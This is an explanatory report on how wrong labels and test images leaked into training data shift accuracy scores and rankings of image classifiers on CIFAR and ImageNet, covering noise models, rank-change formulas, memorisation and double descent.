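# How faulty labels and leaked test images distort comparisons between image classifiers

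## How image classifiers are compared and what can be wrong with the data

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes such as "frog", "truck" or "laptop". Researchers build one by training a model on many pictures that already have a class name, called a label. They compare classifiers by running them on a shared collection of other labelled pictures and counting how often each model's answer matches the label. Some labels are wrong, and some test pictures also appear among the pictures a model was trained on. Either fault can change a model's score and sometimes changes which model looks better.

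### Scores and the sets behind them

A labelled dataset usually comes in three parts. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training. The test set gives the final score, and its images should not be used in training.

The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images on which the model's single best guess matches the label:

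accuracy = (number of images where guess = label) / (number of images)

This formula measures how often a classifier agrees with the labels, whether or not they are correct, so "measured accuracy" is a more precise name than "accuracy". Top-5 accuracy is a looser score that accepts an answer if the label is among the model's top five predictions. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that top-5 scoring does not penalize most of the confusions that arise when a photograph shows several objects, but inflates scores on photographs that show only one.

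Two models should be tested on the same images because images differ a great deal in difficulty. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) identified 151 ImageNet classes that overlap with others or have unclear definitions. OpenCLIP, an image-text model (one that learns from images with captions and can classify without labelled examples), scored 73.5% on those classes and 86.6% on the rest. The same model would score lower on a test set with more of the 151 classes. When two models are tested on the same images, the gap between their scores depends only on the images where one model matches the label and the other does not. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) scored 103 classifiers on the same 50,000 ImageNet images, so a lead of half a percentage point between any two of them is a net difference of 250 images. A modest number of bad labels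 can produce or erase a lead of that size if they affect one model's score more than the other's.

### CIFAR and ImageNet

Most of the evidence on these faults comes from three datasets. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the two small ones. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes of 600 images each, grouped into 20 superclasses such as fish or household furniture. Both are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection since withdrawn because, as the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page notes, such images may contain sensitive information. Each image in that collection came with the search term used to find it. Paid students rejected images that did not fit their term, and the makers then checked the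 students' labels and removed duplicates before splitting the data.

ImageNet can mean either a database of over 14 million images or a smaller set drawn up for a yearly competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "trained on ImageNet" typically refers to the 2012 version of the smaller set. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that this set has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

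The classes come from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into groups of synonyms. For each class, the makers entered the synonyms into several image search engines, in English and in other languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a batch of the results with the class definition and a Wikipedia link, and ticked the images that contained an object of that class. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority ticked it. The number of votes required varied by class, because people agree sooner on "cat" than on "Burmese cat".

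Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, a precision of 99.7%. But when Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. A difference between the two sets probably doesn't explain this gap, because the dataset's makers split them at random from one pool. The gap more likely comes from the question annotators were asked. Asking whether a given label fits an image is a much weaker check than asking which of 1,000 labels fits best, and Tsipras and colleagues found that annotators often accept several mutually exclusive labels for the same object.

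The competition's organisers kept the test set labels secret to prevent cheating, so an ImageNet "test result" today is nearly always a result on the 50,000 images of the validation set. According to Volkov and colleagues, top-1 accuracy on these images is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition.

### Three faults

A label is wrong if it names something that is not in the image, whatever the cause. Wrong labels arise in two different ways.

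*Random label noise* means that some labels are replaced at random, at a set rate, regardless of what the images show. For example, a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck", but it could as easily have been labeled "ship". Accidental labeling errors produce something similar in real datasets, but purely random noise mostly comes from researchers who add it deliberately so that they can control the amount.

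*Impaired labels* are systematically flawed. Some arise because people or search engines confuse similar classes. ImageNet's class "tiger cat" is for striped domestic cats, yet Kisel and colleagues found that tigers, which have their own class, make up a significant part of it. Impairment also covers badly defined classes, such as the separate ImageNet classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and incomplete labels, such as "computer mouse" on a photograph that also shows objects from at least 11 other classes. Of these examples, only the tigers have strictly wrong labels. The label "computer mouse" is correct, and the harm comes from scoring "desk" or "printer" as a mistake.

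*Leakage* is the presence of test images, or near-copies of them, in a model's training data. For example, one ImageNet validation image labelled "computer mouse" has an altered copy in the training set under the label "mousetrap". Leakage is a fault in the images, so it would remain even if every label were correct. The conflicting labels in this pair are an additional problem.

### Uniform, class-dependent and image-dependent noise

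Researchers who simulate label noise classify it by what the error depends on. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard scheme. Let T(i, j) be the probability that an image whose true class is i carries the label j.

In *uniform* noise every class has the same error rate τ, and the errors spread evenly over the other classes. With c classes,

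T(i, i) = 1 − τ, and T(i, j) = τ / (c − 1) for every other class j.

With ten classes and τ = 20%, an image of a frog has an 80% chance of keeping its label and a 2.2% chance of being relabeled as each of the nine other classes. Conventions differ, however. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a version that draws the replacement label from all classes, including the true one, so 40% noise on ten classes makes only 36% of the labels wrong.

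In *class-dependent* noise, some wrong labels are more likely than others. For example, a dog is mislabeled as a cat more often than as a fish. In the extreme case, called pair noise, all the mislabeled images from one class get the same wrong label. Class-dependent noise still assumes that every image in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. In *image-dependent* noise, the probability varies with the image, so a small dark dog seen from behind is more likely to be mislabeled than one facing the camera in daylight.

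Real label errors look most like image-dependent noise. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) explains that annotators mislabel some classes more than others and, within a class, most often mislabel the ambiguous or unusual images. Much of the work on this uses CIFAR-N, a set of new human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced along with a statistical test for image-dependent noise. Three people labelled each image, and the error rate depends heavily on how their answers are combined. For CIFAR-10, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report 9% wrong labels with a majority vote, 17% with one randomly chosen answer, and 40% when the worst answer is deliberately chosen.

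Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also made two synthetic versions of each set of human labels. The first has uniform noise at the same overall error rate. The second matches how often people mistook each class for each other class, but the mislabeled images within each class are chosen at random. If a model trained on the human labels behaves differently from one trained on the second version, the likely cause is which images people mislabeled, because the error rate and class confusions are the same.

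The scheme for planting noise assumes that every image has exactly one true class. It can reproduce errors such as tigers labelled as tiger cats, but it cannot represent a photo of a desk covered in objects from a dozen classes, or two classes that mean the same thing. Experiments with planted noise, even realistic ones, therefore cover only some of the effects of faulty labels.

### Kinds of leakage

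*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) classifies leaks in three ways, one of which is by degree. The training data may contain an exact copy of a test image ("hard" leakage) or a near-duplicate ("soft" leakage), such as a crop, a resized or recoloured copy, or another photo of the same scene. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing pixels, but counts of near-duplicates vary with the similarity threshold, which is a matter of judgement.

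Leaks also differ in whether the training data includes only the test image or its label as well. This depends roughly on the type of model. A *supervised classifier* learns from images with class labels, so a leaked image comes with a label from the list used in the test. An image-text model is typically trained on the leaked image with whatever caption appeared beside it on the web.

Finally, leaks differ in where the test images end up. They can appear in the training set of the same dataset or in a different dataset, as when a web-scale collection includes images from a public benchmark. Leaks between datasets are the more obvious threat to a fair comparison, because they reach only the models that used the contaminated collection, while leaks within ImageNet reach every model trained on its training set.

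Leaked test images often raise a classifier's score, but they can lower it when the training and test labels differ. A supervised classifier that has memorised an image under the label "mousetrap" will tend to predict "mousetrap" in the test, and will be marked wrong if the test label is "computer mouse". Kisel and colleagues found 797 ImageNet validation images with exact copies in the training set, all of them under a different label.

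### Faults in the training set and in the test set

A model trained on faulty data learns from bad examples and may classify new images less accurately. Faults in the test set don't change the model, only how its answers are scored. A wrong test label causes a correct answer to be counted as a mistake and gives credit to any model that makes the same error as the label.

Such undeserved points are rare when label errors are random, because nothing in the training data indicates which test images are mislabeled or what their wrong labels are. Systematic errors are different because the process that put them into the test set usually put them into the training set as well. ImageNet's makers collected the evaluation images up to three years after the training images, but they used the same kind of search queries and asked the same kind of workers the same question. Tsipras and colleagues trace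 many of the errors to that question. Workers saw one class name at a time and did not know what the other classes were. If a search for one terrier breed returned a picture of another, they had little reason to object, and few of them could have told the 24 terrier breeds apart. In such cases the search engine had in effect chosen the label in both sets.

A classifier can learn these habits and score higher as a result. Among 2,156 validation images with several objects, Tsipras and colleagues found 650 where most annotators named something other than the ImageNet label as the main object. Models still predicted the ImageNet label on such images much more often than a random choice among the objects would. For example, in photographs of a soldier wearing a pickelhaube, the spiked German helmet, the uniform is often more prominent. Both objects have their own class, but a model can learn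 from the training set that photographs with both are usually labelled "pickelhaube". Learning this raises its measured accuracy but is little evidence of how well it recognises uniforms.

The training and validation sets sometimes have different faults. In the training set, the class "canoe" contains mainly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats mixed in, but all its validation images show kayaks, which have no class of their own. When Kisel and colleagues gave OpenCLIP the class name "kayak" instead of "canoe", its accuracy on the class rose from 48% to 100%, so the wrong name had caused its earlier errors.

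### Shifted scores, changed gaps and changed order

Bad data can distort a comparison in three ways. It can shift all scores by about the same amount, which misstates how good the models are but leaves the gaps between them about the same. It can change the gap between two models, so that one's lead looks larger or smaller than it is. It can also put two models in the wrong order, so that correcting the data reverses which one scores higher, a reversal called a *rank change*.

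Volkov and colleagues scored ten models, including all three kinds, on 48,114 ImageNet validation images, using both the original labels and their own corrected ones. They class EffNetV2, DINOv3 and EVA-02 as supervised. SigLIP2-g is an image-text model, and GPT-5.4 is a *multimodal language model*, which accepts images and answers in text.

| Pair of models | Lead of the first, original labels | Lead of the first, corrected labels | Distortion |
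|---|---|---|---|
| EffNetV2 and DINOv3 | 0.58 points | 0.54 points | scores shift together |
| EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 | 18.79 points | 13.74 points | gap changes |
| EffNetV2 and SigLIP2-g | 0.33 points | −0.76 points | order changes |

Part of the general rise in scores occurred because the corrected version accepts any class that annotators found in an image. This makes the test easier for every model, so the new percentages are not comparable with older ones. The rule change alone does not explain why some models gained much more than others. GPT-5.4 rose by 5.1 points and EVA-02 by 0.05. This difference is consistent with the account of shared faults, in which a model trained on ImageNet's labels can learn their peculiarities and loses that advantage when the labels are corrected. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found the same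 pattern with an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, where multimodal language models gained up to 10.8 points and closed much of their apparent gap to supervised classifiers.

The rank change in the last row is small. EffNetV2's original lead was about 160 images, and reversals should appear first between models this close. Cleaning does not always favour models that learned from captions. When Kisel and colleagues (2024) removed the validation images that had exact copies in the training set, OpenCLIP rose from 84.61% to 85.27% and the supervised EfficientNetV2 from 85.56% to 86.51%. The supervised model's lead grew from 0.95 to 1.24 points because it had trained on copies of those images with different labels and had been losing more points on them.

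## What theory predicts about scores and rankings

The effect of a data fault on a comparison depends mostly on whether it changes both models' scores in the same way. Random errors in test labels affect both models alike, so they shrink the gap between the scores without changing the ranking. Errors that a model can learn to match, and test images that only one model trained on, can put the worse model ahead. Simple formulas show how large a fault must be to reverse the ranking.

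### Test labels replaced at random

Suppose a test set with K classes has uniform noise, with a share e of its labels wrong. A model with true accuracy A can score a point in two ways. It can name the image correctly where the label is intact, which happens on a share (1 − e)A of the images. It can also name the image wrongly where the label happens to be wrong in the same way, which adds e(1 − A)/(K − 1). So

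measured accuracy = (1 − e)A + e(1 − A)/(K − 1)

Collecting the terms in A gives

measured accuracy = e/(K − 1) + A × (1 − eK/(K − 1))

The first term is the same for every model, so it cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's. The factor in brackets multiplies every model's accuracy, so it also multiplies the gap between any two models. With ten classes and 10% wrong labels, the factor is 0.889. Models with true accuracies of 90% and 92% then score about 81.1% and 82.9%, and the 2-point lead shrinks to about 1.8 points.

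The order stays the same as long as the factor is positive, which requires e to be below (K − 1)/K, or 90% for CIFAR-10 and 99.9% for ImageNet. Most of the labels could be wrong and the better model would still be expected to score higher, because the correct label would remain more common than any single wrong one. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a convention that makes this easier to see, in which a share p of the labels is redrawn at random from all K classes. Every model scores 1/K on the redrawn labels, so they contribute nothing to the gap, and the factor is 1 − p.

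Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of this result for any number of classes. With two classes, the factor becomes 1 − 2e. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, credits this formula to Angluin and Laird (1988).

Under this kind of noise even a perfect model scores only 1 − e, so the best score on a test set bounds the noise. If some model reaches 92%, at most about 8% of the labels can be wrong at random. If e is known, solving the formula for A gives a model's true accuracy. With ten classes, a measured score of 81.1% implies a true accuracy of 90.0% if e is 10%, but 85.3% if e is 5%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) addresses the same uncertainty about noise rates when correcting calibration scores, which measure whether a model's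 stated confidence matches how often it is right. Its method estimates the noise rates and carries their uncertainty through to the corrected score. A mistaken e matters less for rankings, because every value of e below the limit gives the same order.

### How many images a noisy test set needs

The formula describes averages over many possible test sets. In any one test set, chance can hide a small gap more easily than a large one. The number of images needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of the factor by which label noise shrinks it. For two classes, Diochnos gives a bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the noise rate. This is 1.6 times the noise-free figure at 10% noise, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The theorem is about learning, but it treats learning as picking the rule that disagrees least with the labels, which is also how a benchmark's winner is chosen.

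Benchmark makers can reduce label errors by collecting several labels per image and taking a majority vote. But Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, given a large enough budget, collecting one label each for more images is more likely to identify the better of two binary classifiers. Suppose each label is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the expected gap between the classifiers' scores by a factor of 1.32. Spending the same money on three times as many images reduces the sampling error by a factor of 1.73, which improves the comparison more.

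The advantage of single labels can be modest. Suppose two models have accuracies of 80% and 81%, their errors are independent, and the budget covers 1,500 such labels. By a normal approximation, the better model scores higher about 66% of the time with one label on each of 1,500 images, and about 62% of the time with majority votes of three labels on each of 500 images. Perfect labels on 1,500 images would raise this to only about 76%, so the small sample is a bigger problem here than the label noise. Dorner and Hardt's result also assumes that extra images are cheap and that label errors do not systematically favour the worse model.

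### Noise that depends on the class

Developers often have to choose between models using only noisy validation labels. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) try to justify this in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They allow class-dependent noise, as long as the correct label remains the most common one within each class. If one of the candidates is a perfect classifier, it has the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels, and any model that comes close to that accuracy must be nearly perfect.

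This guarantee is weaker than the one for uniform noise because it doesn't cover the order of two imperfect models, which the scores can get wrong. Suppose, for example, that half the images show cats and half show dogs, 40% of the cats are labeled "dog", and every dog is labeled correctly. A perfect model scores 80%.

| Model | Mistakes | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% of cats | 95% | 79% |
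| Second | 4% of dogs | 98% | 78% |

The first model is worse but scores higher. Its mistakes on cats lower its score only a little, since many of those cats are labeled "dog". Ghosh and colleagues needed the same assumption, that the best classifier makes no mistakes, for their result on class-dependent noise, and they call it restrictive. Real models do make mistakes, so using a validation set with uneven label errors to choose between them can lead to the wrong choice.

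Chen and colleagues also bound the sampling error. With 1,000 validation images that have noisy labels, there is a 99% chance that a given model's measured accuracy is no more than 4.8 points above its long-run accuracy on such labels. They consider this bound tight enough for choosing models. It is tight enough to reject a badly tuned model, but much too loose to confirm a lead of a point or less. With 50,000 images, the bound is still about 0.7 points.

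Experiments support the more cautious reading. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) found that accuracy on small noisy validation sets correlated very weakly with accuracy on clean test data. When *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) used imperfect substitute labels to pick the best model from a collection, the chosen model's accuracy was 3.49 points below the true best on ImageNet and 4.28 points below it on one set of CIFAR-10 models.

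### Wrong labels that models can match

For systematic errors, it helps to separate the images by whether their labels are right. Let v be the share of wrong labels in the test set, a the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled images, and m the share of wrong labels that the model's answers match. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − v)a + vm

Suppose model 1 is better on the correctly labelled images, so that a1 is greater than a2. Model 2 still gets the higher score if

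v(m2 − m1) > (1 − v)(a1 − a2)

If v = 0.12, about the share that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet, and model 1 has a true lead of one point, model 2 scores higher once it matches the wrong labels about 7.3 points more often. For example, model 1 scores 81.3% with a = 91% and m = 10%, while model 2 scores 81.6% with a = 90% and m = 20%.

The threshold falls quickly as wrong labels become more common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimated that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets.

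| Share of wrong labels | Extra agreement with wrong labels that cancels a one-point lead |
|---|---|
| 3.3% | 29 points |
| 6% | 16 points |
| 12% | 7.3 points |
| 25% | 3 points |

Under uniform noise, a special case of this formula, a model can match a wrong label only by chance. So m is (1 − a)/(K − 1), which is tiny when there are many classes and nearly equal for two good models. Substituting this value into the condition for a rank change gives the earlier limit, v > (K − 1)/K.

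Differences of 7 points are plausible for real models. Volkov and colleagues' corrections moved the gap between EffNetV2 and SigLIP2-g by 1.09 points, which reversed their order. If the whole change came from the 12% of images with wrong labels, the two models' scores on those images shifted by about 9 points relative to each other. The real figure is probably somewhat different, because the scoring rule also changed.

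*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) reports a larger reversal on CIFAR-10 images with noisy labels. A classifier first trained on unlabelled images scored 46.5%, ahead of one trained by co-teaching (two networks that select training examples for each other) at 45.9%. On clean labels, the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%. If uniform label noise had lowered the first model's score to 46.5%, it would have lowered the second's to about 49%. The wrong labels therefore probably lowered the second model's score more than random errors would have.

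For binary classifiers, Dorner and Hardt derive an equivalent condition that depends only on the images on which the models disagree. Suppose the better model alone is right on 6% of images and the worse model alone on 5%. If the labels are 95% correct on the worse model's 5%, they must be more than 87.5% correct on the better model's 6% for the better model to still score higher. Label errors on other images don't affect the measured accuracy gap between the models. A test set's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it ranks models correctly, because a few errors on images where the models disagree can matter more than many errors elsewhere.

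### Test images in the training data

Leakage has a similar formula. Let l be the share of test images that leaked, s the model's score on them and u its accuracy on the rest:

measured accuracy = (1 − l)u + ls

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) provide realistic values. They compared each CIFAR-10 test image with its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, under two measures of similarity. They counted a pair as near-duplicates if both images showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for differences in zoom, colour or stretch and small shifts in position. About 800 of the 10,000 test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, and most classifiers labelled 99% to 100% of these correctly.

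If a model scores 93% and correctly classifies all of the near-duplicates, which make up 8% of the test images, the other 92% of the images must account for the remaining 85 points. Its accuracy on those images is therefore 85/92, or about 92.4%. Leakage has added at most about 0.6 points if the near-duplicates are otherwise as hard as the rest, and less if they are easier. Recht and colleagues made this calculation because such models lost about 8 points on a new test set, and they concluded that near-duplicates could explain at most one of those points.

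If every model has trained on the same leaked images and classifies them all correctly, leakage shrinks the gap between two models' scores by the factor 1 − l, where l is the leaked share of the test set, but doesn't change their order. In Recht and colleagues' results, the best model scored 97.1%, 4.1 points above the 93% model. Its lead would be about 4.5 points on the images without near-duplicates.

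Unequal leakage is more harmful. If model 1 trained on the leaked images and model 2 did not, model 1 wins despite being worse whenever

l(s − u1) > u2 − u1

Suppose model 2 has an accuracy of 92.8% on every part of the test set. It is better than the 92.4% model, but the leak raises that model's score to 93.0% and puts it in the lead. The size of the gain depends on how many mistakes the leak can remove. A leak of 8% can hide a true lead of up to 0.6 points at an accuracy of 92.4%, and up to 2 points at 75%. The same leak can therefore distort rankings more on hard test sets, where models still make many mistakes.

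These figures assume that the model has learned the right answer for each leaked image. Where training and test labels conflict, s can fall below u. Kisel and colleagues reported scores before and after removing 797 such images from ImageNet's validation set. If those scores cover all the other images, the formula implies that EfficientNetV2 matched only about 27% of the labels on the 797 images and OpenCLIP about 44%.

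### Wrong labels in the training set

Wrong training labels can harm some training methods more than others. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) studied this for two-class problems in *Classification with imperfect training labels*. They asked whether a method is consistent, meaning that its error on correctly labelled data falls to the lowest achievable level as the training set grows.

The main condition is that label noise must not change which class is more likely for a given image. Random flips meet this condition if the flip rate is the same for every image and below one half, but uneven noise may violate it. Suppose that 30% of the labels in class 1 flip and none in class 0. Among images with a 90% chance of belonging to class 1, 63% will still carry that label, so the majority label is correct. Among images with a 60% chance, only 42% will carry it, so a method that learns the majority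 label will learn the wrong class. The condition allows the least noise for ambiguous images, which annotators also mislabel most often.

Where the condition holds, two common methods remain consistent:

- A *k-nearest-neighbour* classifier labels an image by a vote among the k most similar training images. It remains consistent if k grows with the training set but more slowly. Each vote then includes many labels, and random errors are outvoted.
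- A *support vector machine* looks for a boundary between the classes. With a standard kernel (its measure of similarity) it remains consistent if the inputs lie within a bounded range and its tuning parameter shrinks at a suitable rate.

For nearest neighbours with 20 input features and 30% of training labels flipped at random, Cannings and colleagues' formula implies that error above the achievable minimum is eventually about 36% larger than with clean labels, even after retuning k. With either clean or noisy labels, total error still approaches that minimum as the training data grow.

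*Linear discriminant analysis* usually fails to find the best boundary when labels are flipped at random. It estimates how common each class is and where its average lies, then uses those estimates to place a straight boundary. Random flips make a rare class look more common and pull the two averages towards each other. The resulting boundary has the right direction but generally the wrong position, and more data doesn't correct this. The position is right only when the classes are equally common or, if they aren't, when the distance between them is the one value at which the errors in the estimates cancel.

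In Cannings and colleagues' example, 90% of the data belong to one class, 10% belong to the other, and 30% of the training labels are flipped. The lowest achievable error is 7.0%. By their formula, linear discriminant analysis has a long-run error of about 8.6% and detects only about 15% of the rare class, compared with 46% for the best possible rule. Linear discriminant analysis did especially well on this problem with clean labels, but the other two methods overtake it when the labels are noisy and there is enough data. A comparison on noisy training data can therefore favour a method because it tolerates noise. That may be what a developer wants to know, but it does not show which method would be better with clean data.

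The loss function, the quantity that training minimises, can make a similar difference. Ghosh and colleagues showed that the ideal model under mean absolute error stays the same when uniform label noise is added. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for image classifiers, does not meet their condition for this robustness. Noise can even be nearly harmless if it follows the difficulty of the images. In *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, Ahfock and McLachlan (2021) found that annotators' labels carry as much statistical information as the true ones when annotators choose each class with the same probability that it is the true class for that image.

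Most of these guarantees describe very large training sets, and neural networks often have too little data for them to apply. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy problem that has eight possible inputs and 25% wrong labels. With eight training examples, a model can fit every label, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation, and its accuracy on clean data is then 75%. With 32 examples, most labels for each input are correct, and the best-fitting model reaches 100%. Photographs hardly ever repeat exactly, so there are rarely several correct labels for the same image to outnumber a wrong one. A large network can therefore keep fitting wrong labels even with far more training examples than the toy problem needs.

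More data does not fix the problem if the errors are systematic enough. If a search engine in effect chooses the labels, as with ImageNet's terriers, and gives most photographs of a certain kind the wrong breed, a consistent method will learn the wrong label because it is the majority label.

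## Planted wrong labels and accuracy

To measure how much wrong training labels harm a neural network, researchers corrupt a known share of the labels in a training set, train a network on it, and test the network on images whose labels they left alone. Any loss of accuracy then comes from what the network learned, not from changes to the test labels. The loss depends on the share of wrong labels, the number of correct labels that remain, and the kind of mistakes in the wrong ones.

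### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random class. An Inception network, a convolutional design then common for images, still learned all of these labels, but it scored 9.8% on the test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it also fitted the whole training set but scored 85.8% on the test. On ImageNet, a larger version fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

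High training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the training labels are right. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result was also a puzzle for learning theory. Zhang and colleagues found that networks could fit random labels with close to zero training error, which a simple model could not do. Yet the classical explanation for why networks do well on new images is that they are, in effect, simple models.

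When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks learned what they could from the correct labels and memorised the corrupted ones.

Networks do most of their memorising late in training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised 20% to 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks fitted the training set well, then fell as they fitted the wrong labels. A likely reason is that a feature that helps with one frog helps with other frogs, whereas the network has to learn each random label separately. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) found the same order of learning in every network it tested.

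Stopping training early can therefore avoid much of the harm. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, can too. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout slowed the network's fitting of random labels with little effect on accuracy when the labels were real. A comparison of two methods on noisy data may thus partly reflect when each one stopped training.

### High accuracy under heavy noise

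In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported results that seem to contradict this. They added 100 randomly labelled images to MNIST for every correctly labelled one, and a four-layer convolutional network still scored 91% on clean test images. With ten random labels per correct one on CIFAR-10, a 101-layer ResNet (a deep convolutional network) scored 85%. With five per correct one on ImageNet, an 18-layer ResNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 70%.

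The two groups differed mainly in how they added noise. Zhang and colleagues kept the training set at a fixed size, so each random label replaced a correct one. Corrupting ten of every eleven CIFAR-10 labels this way would leave only about 4,500 untouched. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correct labels and added ten times as many random ones. Each image appeared eleven times, with an average of two correct labels (the original and a random one that was right by chance) and one label for each of the nine other classes. The correct label was still the most common one, as the theory of uniform noise requires.

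Repeating the images also gave copies of the same picture conflicting labels, which made it impossible to memorise every label, but this does not seem to explain the result. Accuracy was essentially the same when Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST images and drew the noisy examples from other images in the set. However, they ran this check only on MNIST, an easy dataset.

The training set also has to be large enough. On MNIST, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Rolnick and colleagues also chose the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each noise level, whereas Zhang and colleagues left their settings unchanged. Noisier data needed smaller steps because training averages the corrections from a batch of images, and the corrections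 from random labels roughly cancel out, leaving a weak signal from the correct labels. Larger batches helped for the same reason.

Accuracy also held up under class-dependent noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. But noise lowered some models' accuracy much more than others'. With 100 random labels for every correct one on MNIST, a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, scored about 40%, less than half the convolutional network's score.

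### The cost in extra data

Making up for noise with more data can be expensive. Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, used 90,000 photographs of nine crops and weeds. A robot had taken and labelled them, so the original labels had almost no errors. Beck and colleagues trained a ResNet on subsets of increasing size and found that test error followed a power law:

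error = c × N^α

Here N is the number of training images. α was about −0.62 with correct labels and about −0.38 with 5% of the labels changed at random. By these figures, halving the error takes about 3 times as many images when the labels are correct and about 6 times as many when 5% are changed.

The fitted curve cannot show whether the network was learning more slowly or approaching a minimum error. The validation labels used to decide when to stop training were also noisy, which may have added to the loss.

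Two models' learning curves can cross, so which model wins can depend on the number of training images. With clean labels and up to about 9,000 plant images, a network pretrained on ImageNet, with all but its last layer frozen, beat one trained from scratch. With more images, the network trained from scratch won. If label noise flattens one model's curve more than the other's, the crossing point will move, and a different model may win at a given training size.

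### Double descent

Noisy training labels can also make a larger network do worse than a smaller one. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 20% uniform noise and tested them on clean labels. As the networks grew, test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again:

1. A small network cannot fit all the training labels. Making it larger at first helps it learn the real patterns, but it then starts to fit wrong labels too, and test error rises.
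2. At a certain size, the network can only just fit every label. There is effectively only one way to do so, and bending to each wrong label spoils its answers on other images. Test error peaks here, at the *interpolation threshold*.
3. A much larger network can fit the labels in many ways. Training tends to find one that absorbs the wrong labels while leaving the general pattern mostly intact, so test error falls again.

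This explanation is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues note that theory supports it for linear models, but that the mechanism in deep networks is still an open question. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) illustrates the last stage with a polynomial of degree 1,000. The polynomial passes through every data point but stays much closer to the true function than a curve with barely enough parameters to fit the points.

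The location of the peak in test error depends on the whole training procedure. Nakkiran and colleagues define a procedure's *effective model complexity* as the largest number of training images on which it reaches close to zero training error. The peak appears at the threshold where this number roughly equals the size of the training set. Wrong labels are harder to fit, so adding them moves the peak towards larger networks and makes it higher. On CIFAR-10 without added wrong labels, test error levelled off near the threshold instead of peaking. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found the same pattern in five-layer convolutional networks with 10% and 20% label noise.

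The result of comparing a small and a large network therefore depends on the noise rate. A network that is well past the threshold with clean labels may be at the peak with 20% noise, where it can be less accurate than a smaller one. An even larger network might be more accurate than both.

Training time has a similar effect, because longer training lets a network fit more labels. In a large network, test error can fall, rise and fall again during one training run. A medium-sized network that can barely fit the data does best if training stops early, while a very small one keeps improving as training continues. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise showed the second fall only above a width of 15 (width measures the number of filters per layer). *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*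 found the second fall in only one of its networks, after that network had fitted both the clean and the noisy labels well.

This problem is probably less common in practice than in these experiments. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their ResNets for up to 4,000 passes through the data, and stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak. But on CIFAR-100 they found a peak even with optimal stopping and no added noise.

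### Wrong labels from image searches

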